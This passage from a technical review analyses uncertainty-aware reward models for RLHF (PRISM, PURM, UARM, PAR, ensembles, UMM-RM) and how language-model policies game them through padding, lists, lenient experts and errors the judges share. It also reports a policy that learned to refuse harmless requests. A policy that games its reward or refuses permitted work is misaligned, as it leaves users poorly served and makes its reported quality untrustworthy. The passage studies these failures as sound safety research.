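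Fang and colleagues use a single quantile of the distribution as the reward. Their model predicts one normal distribution per response, so the quantile at level q is μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ, or μ − 1.28σ at the 10th percentile. When they used their anchored model to choose the best of n responses, using lower quantiles led to responses that scored higher on a gold reward model. The model was trained on MultiPref votes, where much of the spread comes from disagreement between annotators, so this is some evidence for penalising disagreement. However, the gold model gives each response a single score, which could not reflect that a minority loved it.

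In a Gaussian model of this kind, comparisons can't distinguish a set of means and standard deviations from the same set doubled. Doubling them doubles every quantile, so a ranking by quantile stays the same. The variance rule's ranking can change, because its penalty quadruples while the means only double. This gives quantiles a practical advantage, though only a partial one for PRISM, whose first-stage formula has a different ambiguity.

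When the reward distribution is a mixture, the choice of quantile determines how large a dissenting group must be for its low scores to count. If 80 per cent of the weight is centred on 2 and 20 per cent on −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 10th percentile is −2 and the 30th is 1.42. The 30th percentile would stay at 1.42 even if the dissenters' scores fell to −20. The exponential formula accounts for both the size of the group and how low its scores are.

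### PURM's overlap penalty

Sun and colleagues measure PURM's uncertainty about a response by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, and they lower the response's reward according to this overlap. If two of these distributions have standard deviations of 1 and means that differ by g, their overlap is e^(−g²/8).

| Gap between means | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
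| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.011 |

A response that scores 6 points above the others receives almost no penalty, and the penalty adds to the incentive to reach such scores. If the effective reward is the mean minus λ times the overlap, raising a response from 2 to 3 points above the others increases the mean by 1 and reduces the penalty by 0.28λ.

The incentive can reverse for a response that scores below the others. As a response 2 points below them gets worse, it becomes more distinct, which reduces its penalty. If λ is above about 3.3, this reduction outweighs the lost score.

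The variance restores some protection. If the extreme response has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, its overlap at a gap of 6 rises from 0.011 to 0.31. The penalty can therefore catch an extreme score to which PURM assigns a high variance, but not one with a low variance. When the means are equal, the same increase in one response's standard deviation instead lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.77. The overlap measures how easily PURM can tell two responses apart, which is useful for ranking them but is a poor guide to whether a score is too high.

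### PRISM's comparison with a baseline

In policy training, Zhou and colleagues score each response against a baseline response that comes with the prompt. The main text of their paper describes the reward as derived from P(A > B), the probability that the policy's response A beats the baseline B. The appendix prints another formula:

R = (μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B) / √(trace Σ_A + trace Σ_B)

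effective reward = c · tanh(R/c)

If μ lists the experts' mean scores and Σ is a diagonal matrix of their variances, the numerator is a sum over experts. Each term is the squared difference between an expert's mean scores for the two responses, divided by that expert's variance for A. The denominator is the square root of the sum of all the variances.

Squares are never negative, so neither is R. With two experts and deviations of 0.5 throughout, it takes these values:

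| A's advantage on humour | A's advantage on safety | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| −1 | −1 | 8 |
| 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 32 |

As printed, the formula doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. It gives its lowest reward to a response that matches the baseline, and the reward rises as the policy moves away in any direction. The formula also contains no router weights, although Zhou and colleagues define one of their variants by leaving those weights out. If all the means and deviations double, the numerator stays the same while the denominator doubles, so R depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores.

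Zhou and colleagues' policies did improve, which would be surprising if the reward had not depended on direction. The most likely explanation is that the code either adds a sign to R or computes P(A > B) as the main text describes. Anyone reusing the method should first check the public repository to see which it does.

A reward of P(A > B) distinguishes better responses from worse ones, but it isn't always pessimistic. With a single expert and a baseline whose standard deviation is 0.3, a response 1 point better than the baseline gets 0.99 if its own standard deviation is 0.3 and 0.83 if it is 1. For a response 1 point worse, the same increase in uncertainty raises the reward from 0.01 to 0.17, which is more than the 0.03 for a response only 0.8 points worse with a standard deviation of 0.3. A policy that is still below the baseline can therefore increase its reward by producing responses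 whose scores are more uncertain.

P(A > B) also does not penalise disagreement between experts. The contested joke, with means of 2 and −2, has a 0.5 probability of beating a baseline that both experts score at 0. A joke that both experts score at 0 has the same probability of beating that baseline. In this respect, the reward fits PRISM's aims better than the pessimistic formula would.

The tanh function limits the reward for very high scores. A value of R well below c passes through almost unchanged, while a value of 3c becomes 0.995c, and any further increase in R adds almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues don't give a value for c. The limit may discourage reward hacking even if the variances are uninformative, because a policy gains little by raising an already high score. GRPO can partly undo this effect because it normally divides the reward differences within a group by the group's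 standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps between responses near the limit.

The cap also complicates the comparison between PRISM's reward formulas. Zhou and colleagues attribute the full formula's advantage over the weighted mean of the experts' scores to the variances, but the weighted mean, as they describe it, also lacks a baseline and a cap. Subtracting a baseline's score alone would make no difference in GRPO, because every response to the prompt would lose the same amount. A cap does matter, so a fair test of the variances would apply the same tanh function to the weighted mean's lead over the baseline.

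## Training policies against uncertain rewards

GRPO, the algorithm behind PRISM's policy experiments, never uses a reward directly. It converts each reward rᵢ in a group of responses into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. The larger an advantage, positive or negative, the more the update raises or lowers that response's probability. An uncertainty estimate can affect the policy only if it survives this conversion.

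### What normalisation cancels

Suppose the policy writes four dark jokes, with rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. An uncertainty penalty of 5 on every reward leaves these advantages unchanged, because the mean also falls by 5. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 also leaves them unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. But a penalty of 1.5 on the first joke alone raises the second joke's advantage to 1.73 and gives the other three −0.58.

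If a reward model is equally unsure about every Welsh joke, GRPO trains the policy on Welsh requests just as strongly as on English ones. To affect this, uncertainty has to differ between responses to the same prompt, or developers have to apply it after normalisation, for instance by multiplying all the Welsh advantages by 0.1.

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each response's reward with that prediction. A penalty shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out in PPO too, once the critic has learned to predict it. A shared scale factor still affects the comparison, because PPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards for that prompt.

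Zhou and colleagues report higher average variances on unfamiliar data and expect them to reduce the influence of unreliable rewards on the policy. GRPO would cancel most of that effect. The table shows four responses to one prompt, with the probability of beating a baseline response as the reward. It compares standard deviations of 1 and 2 for the difference in reward.

| Mean lead over baseline | Probability (deviation 1) | Advantage | Probability (deviation 2) | Advantage |
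|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | −1.38 | 0.40 | −1.35 |

Doubling the uncertainty moves every probability towards one half but barely changes the advantages. PRISM's variances can still affect training when they differ between responses to the same prompt. The published averages cover whole datasets, so they don't show how often that happens.

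### UARM's reliability weights

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes UARM, which applies uncertainty after normalisation. The paper shows how one spurious score can distort training, using four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a long, repetitive one full of buzzwords. The group's mean is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Training then pushes the policy towards the long answer and away from the useful one.

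UARM's reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the rating a response would receive and uses the median as the reward. It also gives an interval meant to contain the true rating 90 per cent of the time. To calibrate this interval, the researchers hold out a fifth of the training data. For each held-out response, they count how many adjacent gaps between quantiles the narrowest stretch must span to include the actual rating. They then choose the smallest count that is enough for about 90 per cent of the held-out responses. The interval for a new response is the narrowest stretch with that many gaps.

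During policy training, UARM converts the interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ and estimates how much of the group's variance reflects real differences in quality:

nᵢ = (width / 1.645)²

v = s² − (average of the nᵢ), or zero if this is negative

new advantage = v/(v + nᵢ) · (rᵢ − r̄)/√v

The factor v/(v + nᵢ) is near 1 for a response with a narrow interval and near 0 for one with a very wide interval. The method adds a tiny constant to v to avoid division by zero.

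If every response in a group has the same noise variance n, the formula gives GRPO's usual advantage multiplied by √(1 − n/s²). This factor is useful because uncertainty shared by all the Welsh jokes now shrinks the update instead of cancelling out. For example, the update is halved when noise accounts for three quarters of the group's variance. The paper describes this case as a return to standard GRPO, but standard GRPO doesn't include the factor.

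The formula only partly fixes the problem in the example with the practical tip. Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1. The long answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, but the useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22. It stays negative because UARM uses the ordinary mean, which the score of 20 has pulled up to 9. A mean weighted by reliability would be about 6, below the useful answer's score. If the long answer's noise variance were above about 173, v would be zero, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the group, including the comparisons among the three reliable scores.

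The noise variance also looks four times too large. A 90 per cent interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so dividing its full width by 1.645 gives two standard deviations instead of one. If noise makes up a quarter of a group's variance, the formula attributes all of the variance to noise and cancels the update instead of reducing it by 13 per cent. Dividing half the width by 1.645 would fix this.

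The paper's results cover only the reward model. The researchers ranked test responses by uncertainty and measured how well each method predicted the ratings of the more certain half. UARM explained 54.3 per cent of the variance in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4 per cent on UltraFeedback and 98.5 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 per cent for the best of the other methods. A method can score well on this measure either by predicting all ratings accurately or by assigning lower uncertainty to its more accurate predictions.

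The abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves it to future work. This omission matters because the 90 per cent guarantee holds only for responses that resemble the calibration data, and training shifts the policy away from such responses. The stronger guarantee, which is meant to hold for each kind of response separately, also assumes that the ratings have a single peak, which would not be true of a joke that half the raters love and half hate.

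### PRISM's three policies

Zhou and colleagues trained policies on open-ended tasks from HelpSteer3-Principle, a dataset not used to train PRISM. Each task has a baseline response and a principle for judging it, such as accuracy of information. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to expand the principles into detailed scoring rubrics, which produced about 10,000 training tasks and 400 test tasks. For a question about the difference between two chains' cheeseburgers, for example, the rubric covers whether the information about each chain is correct. In the printed example, these criteria also appear in the prompt after the user's question.

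The team used GRPO to train three policies, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, with four rewards:

- the full mixture, compared with the baseline response
- the same comparison with equal weights for all experts
- the router-weighted mean of the experts' scores
- a single Bradley-Terry score

During training, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared the policies' answers to the test tasks with the baseline responses. With the single score, the win rate rose early and then collapsed, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The full mixture stayed stable and reached the highest scores. The other two rewards were also more stable than the single score.

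Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained policies on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |
| Weighted mean | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| Equal weights | 2.75 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| Single score | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Untrained | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |

The full mixture comes first for every policy. If the four rewards were equally good, the same reward would come first for every policy by chance once in 16 times, and the full mixture would do so once in 64. But the individual differences are small. If a score near 20 came from 500 independent prompts, its standard error would be about 1.8 points. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs. For Qwen3-4B, training on any of the rewards adds at least 6 points, while replacing the single score with the full mixture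 adds 1.1.

The policies trained on the single score all beat the untrained models on Arena-Hard, by 6.4 points for Qwen3-4B, even though they collapsed on the rubric tasks. Either the collapse did not extend to general quality, or the benchmark scores come from checkpoints saved before the worst of it.

The router's effect is the clearest in this experiment, because the full mixture and the equal-weights version differ only in their weights. The full mixture leads by 1.0, 1.55 and 1.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, equal weighting does worse than even the single score, so a reward distribution is of little use here unless the router gives more weight to the experts that suit the prompt.

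The evidence that the variances help is weaker, because the full mixture also differs from the weighted mean in its baseline comparison and tanh limit. The gap between the two also varies by policy, making up 48 per cent of the mixture's advantage over the single score with the smaller Llama policy, 16 per cent with the larger one and 91 per cent with Qwen3-4B. The equal-weights version has the variances, the baseline and the limit but scores below the weighted mean for all three policies, so those three features together help less than the router does.

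The single score was probably also a weak baseline. If it came from the model used in the accuracy tests, that model was trained on labels that contradicted one another, whereas PRISM's router had learned to use stated criteria, which the rubric tasks supply. A single score trained on consistent comparisons might have lasted longer.

DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the win rates partly measure how well a policy satisfies that model's interpretation of each principle. The judge's template also always places the policy's response first, and language models often favour an answer because of its position. This bias should affect the four rewards similarly, so it matters more for the absolute win rates than for the comparison between rewards. Arena-Hard provides a partial check, since its prompts don't come with these rubrics.

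Zhou and colleagues did not compare PRISM with an ensemble, PURM or any other method that uses uncertainty. They list the learning rate and batch size for policy training but omit the KL penalty coefficient, which can determine whether a policy collapses.

### Could a limit on rewards explain the stability?

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, greatly reduced reward hacking without estimating uncertainty. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), starts with an ordinary reward model and compares each response with a reference response from the initial policy:

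shaped reward = logistic(r − r_ref)

PAR's reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats the reference. It rises fastest when the two responses are equally good and levels off towards 1 as the response gets better. PRISM's probability of beating a baseline is nearly the same quantity, with a mixture and variances added.

Fu and colleagues trained a Gemma2-2B policy with PPO on about 33,000 examples. With the unshaped reward, the reward-model score kept rising while the win rate fell. The table gives win rates, adjusted for response length, against the initial policy on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the data.

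| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1 |
| Limited to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

The simple limit in the second row probably failed because it follows the running mean, so it rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling helped, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

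Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped functions, including tanh, and got higher win rates when they applied them to the lead over a reference response than to the raw score. One reference response per prompt was enough for good results. PRISM's reward also uses a tanh function and one baseline response, while its weighted-mean variant uses neither.

The explanation is less convincing for GRPO, which Zhou and colleagues used. PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the critic, which struggles to predict very large rewards, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO also normalises the rewards within each group of responses, which enlarges small differences near the upper limit of the shaped reward. If four responses lead the reference by 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, their shaped rewards differ by less than 0.003, so PPO would hardly change the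 policy, but GRPO would still give them advantages from −1.65 to 0.91.

A limit can still help GRPO when only one response has an extreme score. Suppose four responses lead the reference by 0, 1, 2 and 12 points:

| Lead over reference | Advantage, unshaped | Advantage, shaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.78 | −1.49 |
| 1 | −0.57 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.36 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 1.71 | 1.19 |

Without shaping, the extreme score pushes the third response below the mean, as in UARM's example. Shaping corrects this and reduces the extreme response's advantage, which is still the largest of the four. The logistic function is increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores. If the score of 12 is wrong, correcting the response's rank requires additional information, such as a reliable uncertainty estimate.

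The results also depend on the base model. Under PPO, training on the unshaped reward eventually failed with both Gemma2 policies and with Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without PAR. Fu and colleagues also found that PAR had a limited effect on the best checkpoint and mainly kept later ones from deteriorating. Limiting rewards could therefore explain some of PRISM's stability, but is less likely to explain its higher peak. Training a policy on the single score's lead over the baseline, with the same tanh limit, would test this directly.

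Nearly all these comparisons use language models as judges. As a check, two of the PAR researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from a later experiment themselves. They preferred the policy's response in 70 and 71.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 68.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge. Each researcher agreed with the judge on about 75 per cent of pairs, almost as often as the two agreed with each other (78 per cent).

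### PURM's penalty under PPO

Sun and colleagues tested an uncertainty penalty more directly in the PURM experiments, by varying its strength while keeping the reward model fixed. They used PPO to train a Qwen2.5-3B policy on prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's, in random order. The table lists each method's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

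| Reward | Peak win rate (%) | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 14.6 | – |
| Single score | 49.1 | 640 |
| Single score with augmented training data | 49.2 | 576 |
| Multi-head Bayesian ensemble | 40.7 | 832 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0 | 896 |
| Ensemble mean minus half the variance | 47.8 | 896 |
| Ensemble minimum | 50.3 | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7 | 960 |

PURM's peak win rate is 5.6 points above the single score's and 4.4 above the ensemble minimum's, although each ensemble needed five reward models. Two of the five-member ensembles peaked 256 steps later than the single score but at lower win rates. Every peak falls on a multiple of 64 steps, which suggests that Sun and colleagues evaluated the policies every 64 steps. If so, PURM peaked only one evaluation later than the five-member ensembles, and its higher win rate is more important than its later peak.

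The policy was trained on the mean reward minus λ times PURM's overlap measure. With λ at 0, it did about as well as with an ordinary single score, so predicting variances brought little benefit by itself. Results were best with λ at 10, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. This comparison is more direct evidence for the penalty than PRISM's experiment is for its variances, because only λ changed.

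It's less clear that the penalty works by making the policy cautious. PURM measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those in its store, which holds up to a million of the most recent distributions from any prompt. Unless each step produced more than about 1,000 responses, the store at step 960 still contained distributions from the start of training. As a policy's scores rise, the distributions for its new responses overlap less with those for its early ones, so its penalty falls.

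For example, suppose every response has a standard deviation of 1, and the policy's mean reward has risen from 0 to 3. If half the stored responses come from before the rise and half from after it, a new response has an average overlap of 0.66, down from 1 before the rise. With λ at 10, the penalty has fallen from 10 to 6.6, so the effective reward has risen by 6.4 points while the mean rose by only 3. The penalty has more than doubled the incentive to seek high scores, which a cautious reward should weaken.

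Sun and colleagues also tried two simpler uses of the distribution, subtracting λ times the standard deviation and drawing a random reward, but both did worse than the overlap penalty. A random draw equals the mean reward on average, so it mainly adds noise. The standard deviation result is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not report tuning λ separately for it. The overlap always lies between 0 and 1, while a standard deviation has no upper limit, so each needs its own λ.

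In two examples, the policy trained on the single score refuses harmless requests, while PURM's policy answers them. Excessive refusal is a plausible kind of reward hacking for a model trained partly on safety comparisons, but two examples don't show how often it happened. The win rates also exaggerate the policies' general ability. A 3-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-4o about half the time has probably learned to produce the responses GPT-4o-mini tends to choose on these prompts. Sun and colleagues also chose each peak using the evaluation results, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

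### A risk-averse policy

Dorka trained two policies with QRM, his quantile reward model. One maximised the expected reward, and the other maximised the exponential utility, which gives extra weight to low rewards. Both started from Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on chosen responses from HH-RLHF. The training algorithm, RLOO, sampled two responses per prompt and subtracted the other response's reward from each one's, so a penalty shared by both cancelled out. Unlike GRPO, RLOO did not divide by the spread of the rewards, so a scale factor shared by both still affected the update.

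By the end of training, the risk-averse policy scored higher at the 5th to 25th percentiles of QRM's reward distribution, while the two policies had similar expected rewards. Dorka concludes that risk aversion produces fewer very poor responses without lowering average performance.

QRM supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the experiment shows only that the policy learned to increase the reward it was trained on. If QRM's whole predicted distribution for some responses were too high, the policy would raise the low percentiles by producing more of those responses. To test Dorka's conclusion, people or a separate reward model would have to rate the worst responses from each policy.

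### Discounting rewards outside language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports the largest reduction, 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, but its experiments did not involve language models. It tested simulated agents in small grid worlds and in Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated robots that learn to move. The method divides an action's estimated value by a measure of uncertainty:

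score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among five value estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5.

In the grid worlds, an agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step, and certain trap squares give a misleading reward of 4. In the final 100 episodes on the 10-by-10 grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the uncertainty-aware agent 274 times. In a smaller test, agents that used both model disagreement and annotator disagreement made about 0 trap visits, compared with 4 for model disagreement alone and 9 for annotator disagreement alone. Agents that estimated uncertainty but didn't use it to discount values made about 14 visits.

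The simulation's design makes this result much less impressive. One annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else, so the annotators' disagreement identifies the traps. But in RLHF, annotators may all make the same mistake, or may disagree about a good response, such as a joke.

The uncertainty-aware agent may also have avoided the traps without completing the task. On the smallest grid, where an episode lasts at most 40 steps, its average true return was −4.0, which equals the penalty for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal. These figures don't support the paper's description of the agent as converging on the goal.

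In Walker2d, the ordinary agents reached returns of about 350, while the uncertainty-aware agent stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movements. The paper attributes the higher returns to exploitation of flaws in the simulator. But standard algorithms normally reach returns of several thousand on this task by walking well, so a return of 350 alone doesn't show that an agent exploited the simulator.

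Developers would also need to change the formula before using it with a reward model. Dividing by uncertainty lowers positive values but raises negative ones. With λ at 2 and a combined uncertainty of 1, a value of −3 becomes −1 and ranks above a value of −2 that has no uncertainty. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so adding a constant to every score could change whether the discount penalises or favours uncertain responses.

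## Errors that all the experts share

Discounting uncertain rewards worked in the grid worlds because the simulated annotators disagreed about the traps. It can't help when all the experts score a response too high by a similar amount and their uncertainty estimates don't rise.

Suppose a humour expert with a weight of 0.6 gives a joke a mean reward of 1.0, and a safety expert with a weight of 0.4 gives it 0.5, both with standard deviations of 0.5. The policy then adds a paragraph of padding that raises each expert's mean by 2 points without improving the joke.

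| | Original joke | Padded joke |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Within-expert variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between-expert variance | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Probability of beating a copy of the original | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The mean minus a variance penalty, the soft minimum and every quantile rise by exactly 2, so none of these pessimistic rules protects against the error. Under the best policy for a given KL penalty β, the padding makes the joke e^(2/β) times as likely relative to other responses, which is about 7 times when β is 1 and 55 times when β is 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting loss of true reward, which depends on this exponential of the error divided by β. A larger β reduces this loss but limits real improvements in the same way.

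### Many heads on one backbone

The experts in PRISM and MiCRo can share errors because each model's heads all read the same frozen network. If padding moves the hidden vector h by d, expert k's mean changes by uₖ · d. PRISM's mean heads start at right angles to one another, but a single shift can still raise all their means. For example, with eight such heads of length 1, moving h by 2 along each head's direction gives a total shift of length 5.7 and raises all eight means by 2. As with the Welsh joke, the standard deviations stay the same if d is at right angles to the variance heads.

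Training can also teach all the heads to reward length. If longer responses tend to win on most attributes, as ArmoRM's correlations with verbosity suggest, each head predicts more labels correctly by scoring longer responses higher. An expert that preferred short answers would disagree with the others about padding, but the verbosity comparisons made from HelpSteer2 count the more verbose response as the winner, so an expert trained on them learns to favour length too.

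Zhou and colleagues suggest giving less weight to samples with high uncertainty. This would help with errors the variance heads detect, but not with a confident error that all the experts share. Developers could look for such errors by padding held-out responses and recording how each expert's mean and deviation change.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this problem. They write judge j's score for a response as

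rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

where q is true quality, bⱼ is the judge's constant offset for the prompt, and eⱼ is its error on this response. Adding any amount to q and subtracting it from every eⱼ leaves all the scores unchanged. The padded joke's scores therefore fit a joke that improved by 2 points just as well as one that every expert overrates by 2. PRISM's experts are meant to measure different qualities, but the same argument applies if each expert's own q rises by the same amount.

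To see what disagreement does measure, split each error into a shared part c and an independent part uⱼ. With J judges,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Suppose five judges each have an independent error with variance 1. The variance of their scores around their mean is 0.8 on average, whether or not they also share an error. The error of the mean score has variance 0.2 without a shared error and 1.2 with a shared error of variance 1. In the second case, each judge's total error variance is 2, so averaging the five reduces error only as much as averaging 1.67 independent judges would. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 2.

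The difference matters more when responses are selected for high scores. Afrin and Shihab show that in best-of-n sampling, the selected response's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, ignoring constant offsets, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. With 64 samples, the bound is 1.3 points without the shared error and 3.2 with it. The bound assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A policy in training may violate this assumption by finding rare, extreme errors.

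Measuring a shared error requires outside information about quality, such as human ratings or an exact checker. A single noisy outside judge isn't enough, because its error looks like an error shared by all the judges under test. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of those of the judges under test, so two closely related language models would be a poor choice.

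### What ensembles fix

The main experimental evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether ensembles stop reward hacking when the members learn from real human preferences. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels for factual consistency instead of preferences.

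The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. Yet two models with different pretraining chose different winners from 16 candidate responses more than half the time, on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models at a time into two kinds of ensemble, one with different pretraining seeds and one with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model compared the results with summaries from the untrained policy:

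| Reward from the 3-billion-parameter models | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3 |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning | 87.3 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0 |

The split between shared and independent errors explains this order. Members with the same pretrained base share the errors from pretraining, so averaging those members doesn't remove them. If the bases differ, some of these errors become independent and average out. Members share errors from the preference data in both cases. PRISM's heads vary even less in one respect, since they share their whole representation and not only its starting point.

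Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward hacking in reinforcement learning was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. Their judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it could share the ensembles' errors. When they instead used PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, they found more reward hacking.

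They then looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensembles had failed to prevent:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to roughly 50 per cent.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they had in common with the post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contradict the source but also less informative.

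Lists appeared about equally often in preferred and rejected answers, so annotators showed no overall preference for them. The reward models still learned to give higher scores to answers with lists, perhaps because annotators preferred lists for some kinds of prompt. Removing obvious imbalances from the training data might therefore not remove the errors that a policy later exploits.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how reward models behave far from their training data. Ensembles can give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad responses, but farther away all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose three members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each unit of some useless feature, and training responses contain at most one unit. If the policy increases the feature from one unit to five, the mean score rises by 4 points.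 The members also disagree more, but a penalty of half the variance rises by only 0.08, far too little to cancel the gain.

### Later evidence on ensembles

Later work supports these conclusions and makes the limits more precise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of separately trained reward models grows, the true reward of a policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward model over all possible training runs. The typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. A large enough ensemble removes the damage if that average is correct, but if the average is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the biased target. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and the paper does not test ensembles experimentally.

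*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure with language models as judges. In its experiments, a model is trained on judgements of its solutions instead of on correct answers. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These problems have known answers, so a biased final judge can't explain the decline. The policy had apparently learned to produce wrong solutions that all the judges rated highly.

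### Exploiting one lenient expert

A router adds a different weakness because it can give most of the weight to one expert. In an equally weighted ensemble of five, if one member scores a response 5 points too high, the mean rises by 1. If a router gives that member a weight of 0.8, the same error raises the weighted mean by 4.

The other experts don't share this error, so disagreement should reveal it, but a confident router also hides the disagreement. Suppose two experts both score a joke at 1, and the policy finds a phrase that raises the first expert's score to 6. The effective reward here is the mean score minus half the between-expert variance.

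| Weight of the lenient expert | Mean | Between-expert variance | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | 5.75 | 1.19 | 5.16 |

With equal weights, the phrase lowers the reward from 1 to 0.38. Once the lenient expert's weight exceeds 0.6, the phrase raises the reward. If developers don't penalise disagreement at all, to avoid penalising jokes that divide people, they lose this protection against the phrase at every weight.

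PRISM and MiCRo limit the problem by giving the router only the prompt. A policy can learn which expert dominates a certain kind of request, but it can't change the experts' weights through its response. In networks with expert layers, the router usually acts on every token, including those in the response, so a policy could in principle choose words that activate a lenient expert.

### UMM-RM's shared and merged experts

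Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to reduce this risk by training several experts and then merging them. Their experts are blocks inside the network's layers, as in Mixtral, so the model gives a single score with no variance. They start from a fine-tuned language model and copy the feed-forward block of each layer they convert into eight experts. One shared expert processes every token with a weight of 0.75. A router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven, which divide the remaining 0.25:

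layer output = 0.75 · F₀(z) + 0.25 · Σₑ πₑFₑ(z)

Here z is the token's vector at that layer, F₀ is the shared expert, and the weights πₑ of the active experts sum to one. Fu and Xue intend the shared expert to learn general preferences and the others to specialise. Because the shared expert always has most of the weight, a single lenient specialist has less influence.

After training, Fu and Xue replace the eight experts in each layer with one block whose parameters are a weighted average of the experts' parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75. The other seven weights start equal, and they adjust them on 1,000 comparisons for at most 200 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0001. If they used Adam, as in the rest of their training, each underlying parameter could move by only about 0.02. The seven weights would then stay within about 4 per cent of one another, so the specialists'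 contribution to the merged model would be close to a plain average.

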